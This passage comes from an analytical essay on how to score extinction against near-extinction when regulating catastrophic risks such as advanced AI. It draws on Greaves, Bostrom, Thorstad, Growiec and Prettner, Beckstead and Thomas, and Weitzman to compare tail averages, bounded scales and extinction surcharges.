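Near-extinction with a *q* of 10 percent, by contrast, removes about a tenth of the future's expected value. That is well short of the 50 or 90 percent that Greaves suggests as a "large fraction", so it is not an existential catastrophe on the ex ante definition. On the ex post definition, it has a 10 percent chance of being one. This affects how we read published risk estimates. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020), Toby Ord's one-in-six figure covers unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. A forecaster using the ex post definition would count a tenth of these near-extinctions towards such a figure, while one using the ex ante definition would count none.

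The choice between ex ante and ex post scoring can also change a tail average. Suppose a policy has a 10 percent chance of near-extinction, with *d* = 8, *q* = 10 percent and *F* = 1,000. Ex ante scoring counts every near-extinction as 8 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 108, so the worst 1 percent of cases average 108. Ex post scoring splits the 10 percent into a 9 percent chance of losing 8 and a 1 percent chance of losing 1,008. The cases without recovery make up exactly the worst 1 percent, so the tail average is 1,008. The table adds a second policy, with a 1 percent chance of extinction and the same immediate loss of 8.

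| Policy | Average over all cases | Worst 1%, ex ante | Worst 1%, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of near-extinction | 10.8 | 108 | 1,008 |
| 1% chance of extinction | 10.08 | 1,008 | 1,008 |

The average over all cases is the same however recovery is scored. The tail average differs because ex ante scoring averages good and bad endings together before the worst cases are selected, which can lower a tail average but never raise it. Policies A and B are unaffected because their catastrophes make up exactly the worst 1 percent of cases, which are all averaged together anyway.

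The best argument for ex post scoring is that ex ante scoring can favor a plainly worse policy. Both policies in the table have a 1 percent chance of losing the future, and the first has a further 9 percent chance of killing nearly everyone, yet ex ante scoring makes the first look more than nine times better. Ex ante scores also depend on when the analyst calculates them. Suppose that a year after the disaster, it was clear that humanity had a 20 percent chance of never recovering from half of the near-extinctions and was certain to recover from the other half. Scored then, each near-extinction in the worse half would count as 208, and the tail average would rise from 108 to 208, although the policy's risks had not changed.

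The case for ex ante scoring is that final outcomes may be unknowable for thousands of years and can depend on almost anything. In Greaves's example, helping someone across a road changes who is later born, which leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. A simple ex post definition would count the help as an existential catastrophe. Tail averages have a related problem. If Ord's one-in-six estimate were right and the analyst attributed every lost future to the policy under review, the worst 1 percent of cases would all be lost futures under almost any policy. Ex post scores can also fail to reflect a change in the odds of recovery. If *q* rose from 10 to 20 percent in the numerical example, the ex post tail average would stay at 1,008, while the ex ante one would rise to 208.

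Greaves finds both kinds of definition reasonable but prefers an ex ante one that also requires the loss to be permanent. Her definition counts the loss an event causes, not the loss it reveals. If people living under a dictatorship discover that it can never fall, the discovery is terrible news, but the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over. A severity scale needs the same rule. Otherwise it would count the loss of the future twice, once when the disaster happened and again when the survivors learned they could not recover.

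Her reasons for preferring an ex ante definition are weaker for a tail average, where combining the possible endings into one outcome can make the worse policy look safer. A regulator who uses a tail average should enter near-extinction as two outcomes, with and without recovery, and count only future losses that are a reasonably predictable result of the disaster. Measures that help survivors rebuild then lower the tail average. In the example, halving *q* to 5 percent would cut it from 1,008 to 508, even if the disaster itself remained just as likely and just as deadly.

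## How large is the lost future, and when does it decide everything?

Comparisons between extinction and smaller disasters depend on how much future there is to lose. The ceiling that the odds of recovery place on the severity ratio does not apply to them.

The best-known estimate of the lost future comes from Bostrom (2013). *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) explains the calculation before criticising it. If one billion people are alive at any time and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ (ten quadrillion) lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom called this conservative because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, since 10¹⁶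 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸.

### How a tail average becomes a probability cap

Assume for now that the survivors of near-extinction are certain to recover, so that only extinction destroys the 10¹⁶ future lives. Policy B, which risks near-extinction, still has a tail average of 3.965 billion deaths. A policy whose only danger is a chance *p* of extinction has a tail average of 100*p* × 10¹⁶, because extinction makes up a share 100*p* of its worst 1 percent of cases. This exceeds policy B's tail average once *p* is above about four in a billion. Policy A's chance of extinction is 0.1 percent, which makes A about 250,000 times as bad as B on this measure.

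The same arithmetic changes what a limit on the tail average does. Let *E* be the score of extinction and *O* the amount that all other disasters add to the tail average. As long as *p* is below 1 percent,

CVaR = 100*pE* + *O*.

A rule that the tail average must not exceed *K* therefore requires

*p* ≤ (*K* − *O*) / (100*E*).

If *K* is four billion lives, a developer has to show that its project's chance of causing extinction is below four in a billion, and lower still if the project has other dangers. Nobody can estimate the risk from advanced AI that precisely, so the decision would depend on a guess.

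Suppose the regulator raises *K* to ten trillion lives so that some projects can pass. *O* can never exceed 7.92 billion, the score of near-extinction, so it now uses up less than a thousandth of the limit. The rule has become a cap of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of extinction. A policy certain to kill 99 percent of people would pass if it had no chance of killing everyone.

The reason for preferring a tail average to a cap was that it distinguishes ten million deaths from 7.92 billion. Once the score for extinction includes 10¹⁶ future lives, that difference hardly affects the result. Allowing for failed recoveries changes only which events the cap covers. If a tenth of near-extinctions destroy the future, each near-extinction counts as roughly a tenth of an extinction, and the rule caps the total chance of losing the future.

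Bostrom had earlier drawn a similar conclusion about ordinary expected value. According to *Existential risk*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, he argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by over ten million years. For a utilitarian, maximising expected utility then simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" A tail average, which covers only the worst cases, gives extinction even more weight when near-extinction is common. If we average over all cases, an extinction chance of about eight in ten million is needed to outweigh the certainty of near-extinction. If we average over only the worst 1 percent, a chance of eight in a billion is enough.

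### When extinction fills the tail

A tail average also stops responding to other disasters once the chance of extinction reaches 1 percent, because extinction then makes up the whole tail. This happens even if the score counts only deaths.

| Chance of extinction | Other dangers | Tail average, present deaths only | Tail average with 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Policy B's | 3.965 billion | 3.965 billion |
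| 4 in a billion | None | 3,200 | 4 billion |
| 0.1% | Policy A's | 0.809 billion | 1 quadrillion |
| 1% | Any | 8 billion | 10 quadrillion |
| 20% | Any | 8 billion | 10 quadrillion |

In the last two rows, adding a 50 percent chance of near-extinction would change nothing.

Whether AI risk is already in this range depends on whose estimate we use. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list an estimate of 0.38 percent from superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. At that level, halving the risk would roughly halve the tail average. They also report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with about three points coming from AI. If all three points meant extinction, halving the risk would not change the tail average. Even the Metaculus figure may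 be too low, because forecasters who wrongly predict survival face no penalty if humanity goes extinct.

Widening the tail or averaging over all cases would solve this problem, but the 10¹⁶ future lives would still have nearly all the weight.

### A future that might end anyway

Bostrom's figure describes how many people the Earth could support, but humanity may not last long enough for all of them to live. Preventing one AI catastrophe does not prevent later pandemics, wars or AI catastrophes. Extinction destroys the future we could otherwise have expected, so its score has to allow for these other risks.

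The simplest way to estimate the size of the lost future is to assume that humanity has the same chance *h* each year of dying out from some other cause. Humanity would then last another 1/*h* years on average, or 1,000 years if *h* is 0.1 percent. With a constant population of eight billion, extinction would destroy 80 billion hundred-year lives on average, about 1/125,000 of Bostrom's figure.

To find the severity ratio, we also need to know what near-extinction costs. Suppose the population falls to 1 percent of its former size and then grows by the same number of people each year, returning to normal after 200 years. The average shortfall over that period is 49.5 percent, so without any background risk the disaster costs as many years of life as 99 years of a full-sized population. Background risk lowers this cost slightly, because humanity might die out before the 200 years are over.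 If *T* is the recovery time and we score both outcomes by the years of life lost, the ratio is

*R* = 1 / {0.99 × [1 − (1 − e^(−*hT*)) / (*hT*)]}.

| Yearly chance of extinction from other causes | Average time left | Hundred-year lives lost in extinction | Severity ratio | Chance of extinction that outweighs policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 8 billion | 1.8 | 0.28% |
| 0.22% (20% a century) | 450 years | 36 billion | 5.2 | 0.1% |
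| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 80 billion | 11 | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 800 billion | 102 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 8 quadrillion | 1 million | 5 in a billion |

In the first four rows, the future matters without outweighing everything else. At 0.1 percent a year, for example, extinction is 11 times as bad as near-extinction, and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would not come close to outweighing policy B. The extreme results return only in the last row.

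The ranking of policies A and B reverses at a ratio of about five, so A is worse if the background risk is below about 21 percent a century. Someone who expects humanity to face a one-in-six risk every century should therefore choose B, though its advantage is small.

Growiec and Prettner offer a rough guide to the size of *h*. They think natural risks alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of 10 or 100. Dividing 300,000 years by these factors gives 3,000 to 30,000 years, and a severity ratio of about 30 to 300. These figures exclude the risk from AI. Growiec and Prettner fear that, without reliable safeguards, a world that escaped one AI catastrophe might suffer another within a few decades. If that is likely, the ratio would fall to about 1.2.

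### Why pessimism lowers the score

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's calculation makes an enormous change look small, because its reduction of a millionth of a percentage point refers to the total existential risk over a billion years. People today cannot affect most of that risk. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, the risk in each century has to be below about two in a million. Many of the people who worry most about existential risk put it at 15 to 20 percent for this century, roughly 100,000 times higher.

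Thorstad reworks a biosecurity estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1 percent of its initial level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for the next million years. On one of their three estimates of the risk, the programme would cost $18 to $50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad finds that the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 if humanity faces a total extinction risk of 20 percent a century and the programme helps only in this century. If the total risk is 1 percent a century, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000. He compares these figures with about $100 for the best global health charities.

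The entire increase comes from the shorter future. At 20 percent a century, humanity lasts about five centuries on average instead of 10,000 centuries, so extinction eliminates 2,000 times fewer years of life. Some governments would still pay these prices, since many value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

*High risk, low reward*, also by Thorstad, starts from a model by Toby Ord in which every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. This is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20 percent and 999 centuries' worth at 0.1 percent. (It is a little lower than the corresponding figure in the table above because the model gives no credit for a century in which humanity dies out.)

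In Ord's model, halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent. Halving the higher risk reduces the probability more, but the higher risk also shortens the future being protected, and the two effects cancel. Only the second effect matters for a severity score, because the tail average already includes the probability. Pessimists about humanity's long-term survival should therefore score extinction lower than optimists do.

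Growth can raise the score a lot. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, the future is worth 20 centuries at a risk of 20 percent per century and almost a million at 0.1 percent. But growth isn't guaranteed. Thorstad notes that standard population models give a significant chance that the human population will fall well below the one billion in Bostrom's example.

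### If the danger passes

Ord and others reply that today's risk is a poor guide to the risk in later centuries. The "time of perils" hypothesis is that humanity has recently acquired the means to destroy itself and has not yet learned to control them, but that the risk will fall to a low level and stay there if humanity survives the next few centuries.

*High risk, low reward* extends Ord's model to cover this case. The table uses its formula to show the value of the future, measured in centuries like the present one, when the risk is 20 percent a century during the dangerous period.

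| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 641 | 111 | 4 |
| 0.01% | 6,401 | 1,077 | 4 |

Near-extinction in the 200-year example removes roughly one century's worth of human life, so these numbers are also approximate severity ratios. The ratio is high only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity is very unlikely to survive it, so the later risk hardly affects the ratio.

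Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall this much. One hope, which Ord takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity will become wiser as well as more powerful. For example, if humanity were more united, each government would care about protecting everyone, not just its own citizens. But India and China each contain more than 15 percent of the world's population, so unity would multiply the number of people their governments cared about by less than seven. For the United States, with about 4 percent, the factor would be about 25. That could help, but the hypothesis may require risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

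Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more detailed argument based on economic growth. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, under a range of assumptions, risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but points out that consumption drives the risk in the model, while most pessimists blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from the Earth can also be used to direct them towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, but each country has a reason to let others pay.

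These objections make a safe future less likely, but even a small chance of one can account for most of the expected length of the future. Suppose we think there is a 99 percent chance that the risk will stay at 0.1 percent a year and a 1 percent chance that it will fall to one in a million per century. Humanity would survive for an average of 1,000 years in the first case and 100 million years in the second. The overall average is about a million years, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. To bring the expected future down to a few thousand years, a sceptic has to be almost certain that humanity will never become safe, and neither of Thorstad's papers shows that.

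Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* draws a more reassuring conclusion from a larger set of models. It combines several patterns of risk, including declining risk and recurring dangerous periods, with several patterns of growth in value. In all 20 combinations, reducing the risk has a finite value, even over an infinite time. Rethink Priorities infers that a minuscule credence in one scenario will not overshadow the rest, and that astronomical value "might be off the table after all." This inference is too quick, because a finite value can be large enough to outweigh everything else at a credence of 1 percent, as the million-year average illustrates.

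In the same models, the value of a safety measure depends heavily on how long its effects last. This affects how much we should pay for the measure, but not how bad extinction would be.

### Extinction risk as a reason for impatience

Economists usually keep the value of the future finite by discounting it, giving less weight to benefits the later they arrive. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask how much of this discounting can be justified by the risk of extinction.

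In their model, each person has a constant chance of dying in any period, and humanity has a separate constant chance of dying out. Someone who cares only about their own consumption treats the two risks alike, because either would end that consumption. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves treats the risks differently, because if births replace deaths, the family continues after any one person dies, but no number of children protects it against extinction. With a constant population and no other source of impatience, the long-run discount rate equals the extinction risk.

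This gives the same weights as the constant yearly chance *h*. A future that has a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year should have a discount rate of 0.1 percent. Large economic models typically use about 5 percent, which lowers the severity ratio to 1.1, just as a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction would. Most of that 5 percent must come from something other than extinction risk, such as people's preference for having things sooner. A regulator who uses an ordinary discount rate in a severity scale therefore gives the distant future very little weight, even if unintentionally.

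Paradoxically, people who come to believe extinction is more likely also become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner note one exception: when people believe that a measure will lower the risk. The exception matters because reducing *h* itself from 1 to 0.1 percent makes the expected future ten times as long, even though avoiding a single chance of extinction protects only a tenth as much future when *h* is 1 percent as when it is 0.1 percent.

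*The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept for the sake of faster growth. In the main example, AI that can do all human work raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, unless it kills everyone immediately. The planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year, so well-being a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as well-being today. The acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which the model represents as θ.

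| θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5. At that value, the benefits of growth have a ceiling, and people today are already close to it, so they have little to gain by taking the risk. But the result also depends on where the scale of well-being starts. Their published figures correspond to present consumption about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value. If it were only 50 times that level, people would have more to gain from growth, and a risk of almost 9 percent would be acceptable under the same formula.

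They also calculate that, with θ at 1, which favours growth, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Fast growth partly explains this. If the economy grows 30 percent a year, living on an eighth of what people would otherwise have delays getting rich by only about seven years. But even with growth of 5 percent a year, the planner would still give up about 71 percent.

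Like Jones's model, this one supports strong measures against extinction while giving almost no weight to people who live several centuries from now.

### Should a tiny chance be able to decide?

Some philosophers accept that a large enough future should dominate. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that for any benefit we could have for certain, a tiny chance of some much greater benefit would be better. One of his arguments starts with a case where we can save 1,000 people for certain. A 99 percent chance of saving a larger number seems better, if the number is large enough. It also seems better to keep making similar trades, each time accepting a slightly lower chance of saving many more people.

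Suppose each trade lowers the chance by 1 percent of its current value and raises the number of people saved by 2 percent. After 1,375 trades, we have a one-in-a-million chance of saving about 670 trillion people, which is well within Bostrom's estimate. Anyone who prefers the original 1,000 has to reject one of the trades, although each looks much like the one before, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Someone who thinks 2 percent is too small can ask for a larger increase at each step, but the final trade may then involve more people than the future will contain.

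Wilkinson also argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism but accepts some other plausible principles must let their choices depend on how much value exists in distant times and places they cannot affect. A decision about AI safety could then depend on how well life was going in another galaxy, which would be strange.

The case against fanaticism is partly about evidence. We may have grounds for saying that a project's chance of causing extinction is nearer 1 percent than 0.01 percent, but we have none for choosing between four in a billion and four in a trillion. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that thousandfold difference could determine which policy we choose. The decision would then depend on the least reliable number in the analysis, and anyone could change the decision by describing a new, barely possible route to extinction.

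Critics such as Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith would ignore sufficiently small probabilities. This avoids the problem, but regulators would need to apply such a rule to all projects together. If they judged each project separately and ignored any chance below one in a million, they could approve 10,000 projects that each had a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If the risks were independent, the combined chance would be about 0.9 percent.

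Ignoring tiny probabilities would not settle most disputes about AI, because the estimates are rarely that small. Policy A's 0.1 percent chance of extinction is lower than the superforecasters' figure, and few people would call it negligible. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives included, using a tail average would make that 0.1 percent chance score more than 100,000 times worse than the certain death of 99 percent of humanity followed by a certain recovery. Someone can take a 0.1 percent chance of extinction very seriously and still find that result impossible to accept.

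## Can the lost future count for much without deciding everything?

Extinction determines the result of almost every comparison if we count 10¹⁶ future lives, but it scores barely worse than near-extinction if we count none. Several methods score extinction as much worse than near-extinction while still allowing smaller disasters to affect decisions, though their ethical drawbacks differ.

### A limit on the value of the future

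Rescaling the scores so that extinction counts as 1 doesn't help, because it only changes the unit. With 10¹⁶ future lives, extinction is still 1.26 million times as bad as near-extinction.

A more promising idea is that each additional life adds less value than the one before, and the total value of the future has a limit. Suppose a future in which *n* people live is worth *n* / (*n* + *K*), where *K* is 100 billion. Its value is 1/2 at 100 billion lives and approaches 1 as *n* grows. The loss from extinction can therefore never exceed 1.

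Unfortunately, the limit makes extinction dominate even more, because it shrinks the loss from near-extinction much further than the loss from extinction. A future of 10¹⁶ lives is so close to the maximum that losing 7.92 billion of them lowers its value by about eight trillionths, while extinction removes all of them and lowers it by almost 1. The severity ratio therefore rises from 1.26 million to about 126 billion.

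Some population theories limit the value of extra lives for a different reason, which is to avoid Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, rank everyone who ever lives from the worst-off to the best-off and give each person slightly less weight than the one below. The value of a population is

Σ *β*ʳ × [*u*(*x*ᵣ) − *u*(*c*)],

where *x*ᵣ is the lifetime well-being of the person at rank *r*, *u* converts well-being into value, and *c* is a level that a life has to exceed before its existence can improve the world. The discount factor *β* lies between 0 and 1. Because the weights shrink geometrically, any number of equally good lives is worth less than 1/(1 − *β*) times one such life at full weight. If *β* is one hundred-billionth below 1, for example, the limit is 100 billion lives.

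Ranking people by well-being avoids part of the problem that a simple limit has. People killed young in a near-extinction would be among the worst-off in history, so their losses would keep much of their weight no matter how many happier people came later. The severity ratio would then depend mainly on *β*.

Spears and Stefánsson, in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, ask how close to 1 *β* has to be. They imagine a future of a trillion people whose lives are five times as good as a happy professor's life today. Adding one such professor moves a trillion happier people up a rank, which reduces the weight on their lives. Few of us think the professor's existence makes history worse, but *β* has to be at least 0.999999999999777 to avoid that conclusion.

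At that value, the theory is close to the total view. It takes 1.13 trillion lives to outweigh 10 billion lives that are each a hundred times as good, compared with 1 trillion under the total view. If we repeat the test with 10¹⁶ happy people in the future, *β* has to be so close to 1 that the future keeps about 90 percent of its undiscounted value, and extinction dominates again. Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge that a defender could instead limit how much any one person's well-being can be worth, but then a large enough gain to someone already very well off would add no value.

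Rank discounting also fits poorly with a tail average. Asheim and Zuber leave open how to extend rank discounting to uncertain outcomes. The obvious way is to average the rank-discounted values. However, *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) shows that this violates a dominance principle the paper defends, a weakened form of the rule that better chances make a better prospect.

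### A limit on the loss

A limit works better on the loss itself, measured from the path that humanity is now on. If a catastrophe costs *x* lives, counting both deaths and future people who never live, its score is

*x* / (*x* + *K*).

With *K* again at 100 billion, ten million deaths score 0.0001, near-extinction scores 0.073 and extinction scores 0.99999, so extinction counts as about 13.6 times as severe as near-extinction. Policy A, with a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, has a tail average of 0.100. Policy B, with a 0.5 percent chance of near-extinction, has a tail average of 0.037. A is therefore 2.7 times as bad as B, instead of 250,000 times.

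The scale also keeps smaller disasters roughly in proportion to their death counts. Near-extinction is 734 times as bad as ten million deaths on this scale, and it kills 792 times as many people. This is an advantage over other scales that flatten large losses. For example, raising the number of lives lost to the power 0.186 would give the same severity ratio of 13.6, but it would make near-extinction only 3.5 times as bad as ten million deaths, and ten million deaths only 20 times as bad as one death.

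The table shows how the severity ratio depends on *K* and on the number of lives lost in extinction. The number lost in near-extinction is 7.92 billion throughout.

| Lives lost in extinction | No limit | *K* = 10 billion | *K* = 100 billion | *K* = 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 10 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 9.4 |
| 800 billion | 101 | 2.2 | 12 | 57 |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.26 million | 2.3 | 13.6 | 127 |
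| 10²⁰ | 12.6 billion | 2.3 | 13.6 | 127 |

Going down a column, the size of the future soon stops mattering. A regulator would no longer need to know whether humanity could settle other planets. But going across a row, *K* matters a great deal. For a very long future, the severity ratio is close to

1 + *K* / 7.92 billion.

Choosing *K* therefore sets the ratio. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that the last step is the larger one needs a ratio above 2, and so a *K* above 7.92 billion. A ratio of 5, at which the preferred policy switches between A and B, requires a *K* of about 32 billion. The formula gives no reason to prefer one value of *K* to another.

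The order of calculation also matters when recovery is uncertain. Suppose humanity never recovers from a tenth of near-extinctions. If an analyst scores the outcomes with and without recovery separately and then averages the scores, near-extinction scores 0.166 and the severity ratio is 6. If the analyst averages the lives lost first and then scores the result, the average loss is about 10¹⁵ lives and near-extinction scores 0.9999, almost the same as extinction. This is another reason to enter near-extinction as two separate outcomes.

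### Objections to bounded scales

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. The first is *recklessness*, a preference for tiny chances of vast gains, which is roughly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. The second is *timidity*, which means that some slight fall in the probability of a gain can outweigh any increase in its size. The third is that prospect A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Expected value maximisation is timid if value has an upper limit and reckless if it does not.

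To see why timidity is hard to accept, suppose that a machine has a 10 percent chance of operating and will save 1,000 people if it does. On a timid theory, this might be at least as good as a 9.9 percent chance of saving any number of people, however large. An improved machine saves 10,000 people when it operates, except that one time in a hundred it saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 one time in a hundred. Each change seems clearly worthwhile, since it multiplies the usual benefit by ten and at worst saves one fewer person. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who accepts the timid theory has to reject at least one of the changes, or deny that together they make the machine better.

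Limits on value can also produce strange reasons for action. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out that the records are false and the past was terrible. If the past was as good as the records suggest, the world's value is already near its limit, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It could then be better to choose a benefit to a few people that arrives only if the records are false. Distant galaxies can affect a decision in the same way, as in Wilkinson's argument.

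A limit on losses encourages gambling. If *K* is 100 billion, a policy with a 1 percent chance of losing a trillion future lives, perhaps by leaving the population permanently smaller, has a tail average of 0.909. A policy with a 0.9 percent chance of losing all 10¹⁶ lives has a tail average of 0.900, so it scores as slightly safer even though it loses 9,000 times as many lives on average. Beckstead and Thomas find this sort of risk-seeking especially implausible. They also doubt the idea behind a limit on losses, since further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

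Measuring losses from the present path answers some of these objections. Past people and distant galaxies are left out of the calculation because the policy does not affect them. But the score depends on which path losses are measured from. A single loss of a trillion lives scores 0.909, but if the same loss is split into ten successive losses of 100 billion, each measured from the path just before it, each scores 0.5 and the total is 5. To avoid this, a regulator would have to measure every policy from the same path and add up all its losses before scoring them.

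Unlimited scales have serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that, if preferences are transitive, a reckless theory must violate one of two very plausible principles. One is that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. The other is that an option is better than a gamble if it is better than every possible result of the gamble. Reckless theories also tend to rank any chance of an infinite gain above every finite gain. And people who average utilities across moral theories cannot easily avoid recklessness, even if they think timidity is correct, because the average is reckless whenever any of the theories is.

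*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a blog post responding to this paradox, argues that it isn't irrational to set formal decision theory aside when it leads to bad results. This is a reasonable defence of a bounded severity scale, which only has to give sensible results for the policies under review. But regulators would need to check where those policies fall on the curve. With *K* at 100 billion, a catastrophe that permanently cost humanity 1 percent of a 10¹⁶-life future would score 0.999. Such a scale can compare recoverable disasters with extinction but can't distinguish between different permanent losses.

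### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have faced a similar problem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) considers a society that is unsure how badly warming could reduce its future consumption. Finite evidence cannot establish how likely the most extreme outcomes are, so their estimated probability falls fairly slowly as they get worse. The harm from losing another unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In Weitzman's model, this harm grows faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite, a result he calls the dismal theorem.

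To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, *D*, below which society in effect dies. It comes from a parameter *λ*, which resembles the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation as a whole:

*D* = [1 + (*η* − 1)*λ*]^(−1/(*η* − 1)).

*η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and present consumption is set to 1. If *η* is 2 and *λ* is 100, the minimum is about 1 percent of present consumption, and an extra unit of consumption at that level is worth about 10,000 times as much as one today. If *λ* is 1,000, the minimum is about 0.1 percent, and the extra unit is worth about a million times as much.

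Weitzman warns that any such limit leaves "uncomfortably big numbers whose exact value depends nonrobustly upon artificial constraints." The warning also applies to *K*, because the bounded severity scale makes the result depend, rather than on the size of the future, on a number that somebody has to choose.

Economists disagree about how widely the theorem applies. Nordhaus (2010) argues that it holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and risk aversion. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts the criticisms into three groups. Some critics say the theorem is irrelevant to policy, because an infinite price for the first small transfer to the future does not mean that society should transfer everything. Others question whether extreme outcomes are as likely as the theorem assumes. Millner thinks extensions of the theorem can answer both criticisms.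 He accepts the third criticism, that the theorem uses an unsuitable measure of utility. Other measures give finite answers even when extreme outcomes remain fairly likely.

However, limiting each person's utility does not necessarily limit the loss to society. Millner shows that if people differ in their aversion to risk, the combined loss can be infinite even though each person's loss is finite, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total. The number of people also matters, since 10¹⁶ limited losses still add up to an enormous one.

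Millner proposes critical-level utilitarianism, which counts a life only by how far its well-being exceeds a chosen level. This gives less weight to catastrophes that prevent people from existing. But a level halfway between a neutral life and a typical future one would only halve the value of the lost future, from 10¹⁶ lives' worth to 5 × 10¹⁵.

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky has criticised standard methods for giving rare catastrophes too *little* weight. Her axioms for choice under catastrophic risk require a rule for ranking options to be sensitive to both rare and frequent events. By her definition, a rule is insensitive to rare events if, whenever it ranks one option above another, changing only what happens in sufficiently improbable events can never reverse that ranking.

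Any tail average of bounded scores is insensitive in this sense. If scores run from 0 to 1, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance can change a 1 percent tail average by at most one ten-millionth. Rules that satisfy Chichilnisky's axioms add a term to the expected value that depends on extreme outcomes, however improbable they are. A simple rule similar to these would combine the average loss with the worst possible loss.

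For AI policy, such a term would probably be either useless or overwhelming. Almost any policy leaves some chance of extinction, so the worst possible loss would be the same for nearly all of them. But a policy that somehow reduced that chance to exactly zero would gain a large advantage over one that reduced it to one in a trillion. Accepting insensitivity to very small probabilities seems reasonable if it avoids this.

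### A surcharge for extinction

A simpler approach is to count deaths and add a fixed penalty if humanity dies out. With a penalty of *S* billion deaths, the severity ratio is

*R* = (8 + *S*) / 7.92.

A penalty of about 32 billion death-equivalents gives a ratio of 5 and makes policies A and B almost equally bad. Smaller disasters keep their ordinary death counts. The table compares this penalty with the other scales, using a *K* of 100 billion for both limits. The last column shows the chance of extinction at which a policy with no other dangers would be as bad as policy B.

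| Scale | Severity ratio | Ten-million-death disasters as bad as one extinction | Chance of extinction that matches policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | 1.01 | 800 | 0.5% |
| Deaths plus 10¹⁶ future lives | 1.26 million | 1 billion | 4 in a billion |
| Limit on the value of the future | 126 billion | 100 trillion | 4 in 100 trillion |
| Limit on the loss | 13.6 | 10,000 | 0.037% |
| Deaths plus a 32 billion surcharge | 5.1 | 4,000 | 0.099% |

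The surcharge is easy to understand. A committee could discuss whether the end of humanity is as bad as another 32 billion deaths much more easily than it could discuss the curvature of a formula. Someone who agrees with Frick that humanity has value for its own sake might also think a fixed amount describes this value better than a count of future lives.

But a fixed amount adds the same 32 billion to extinction's score whether humanity would otherwise have survived for another century or another million years. One solution is to count future lives in full up to a maximum of 32 billion. Losing a future of eight billion lives would then add eight billion to the score, and losing any future of 32 billion or more would add 32 billion.

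The surcharge also makes the score depend heavily on whether a few people survive. If a refuge kept 10,000 people alive when everyone else died, the score would fall from 40 billion to just under 8 billion, even if the survivors had no hope of rebuilding. To avoid this, the regulator could apply the surcharge whenever humanity permanently loses its future, whether or not anyone survives. If a tenth of near-extinctions led to that loss, near-extinction would score 11.1 billion on average, and the severity ratio would fall to 3.6. Restoring a ratio of 5 would require a surcharge of about 63 billion.

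### Separate limits

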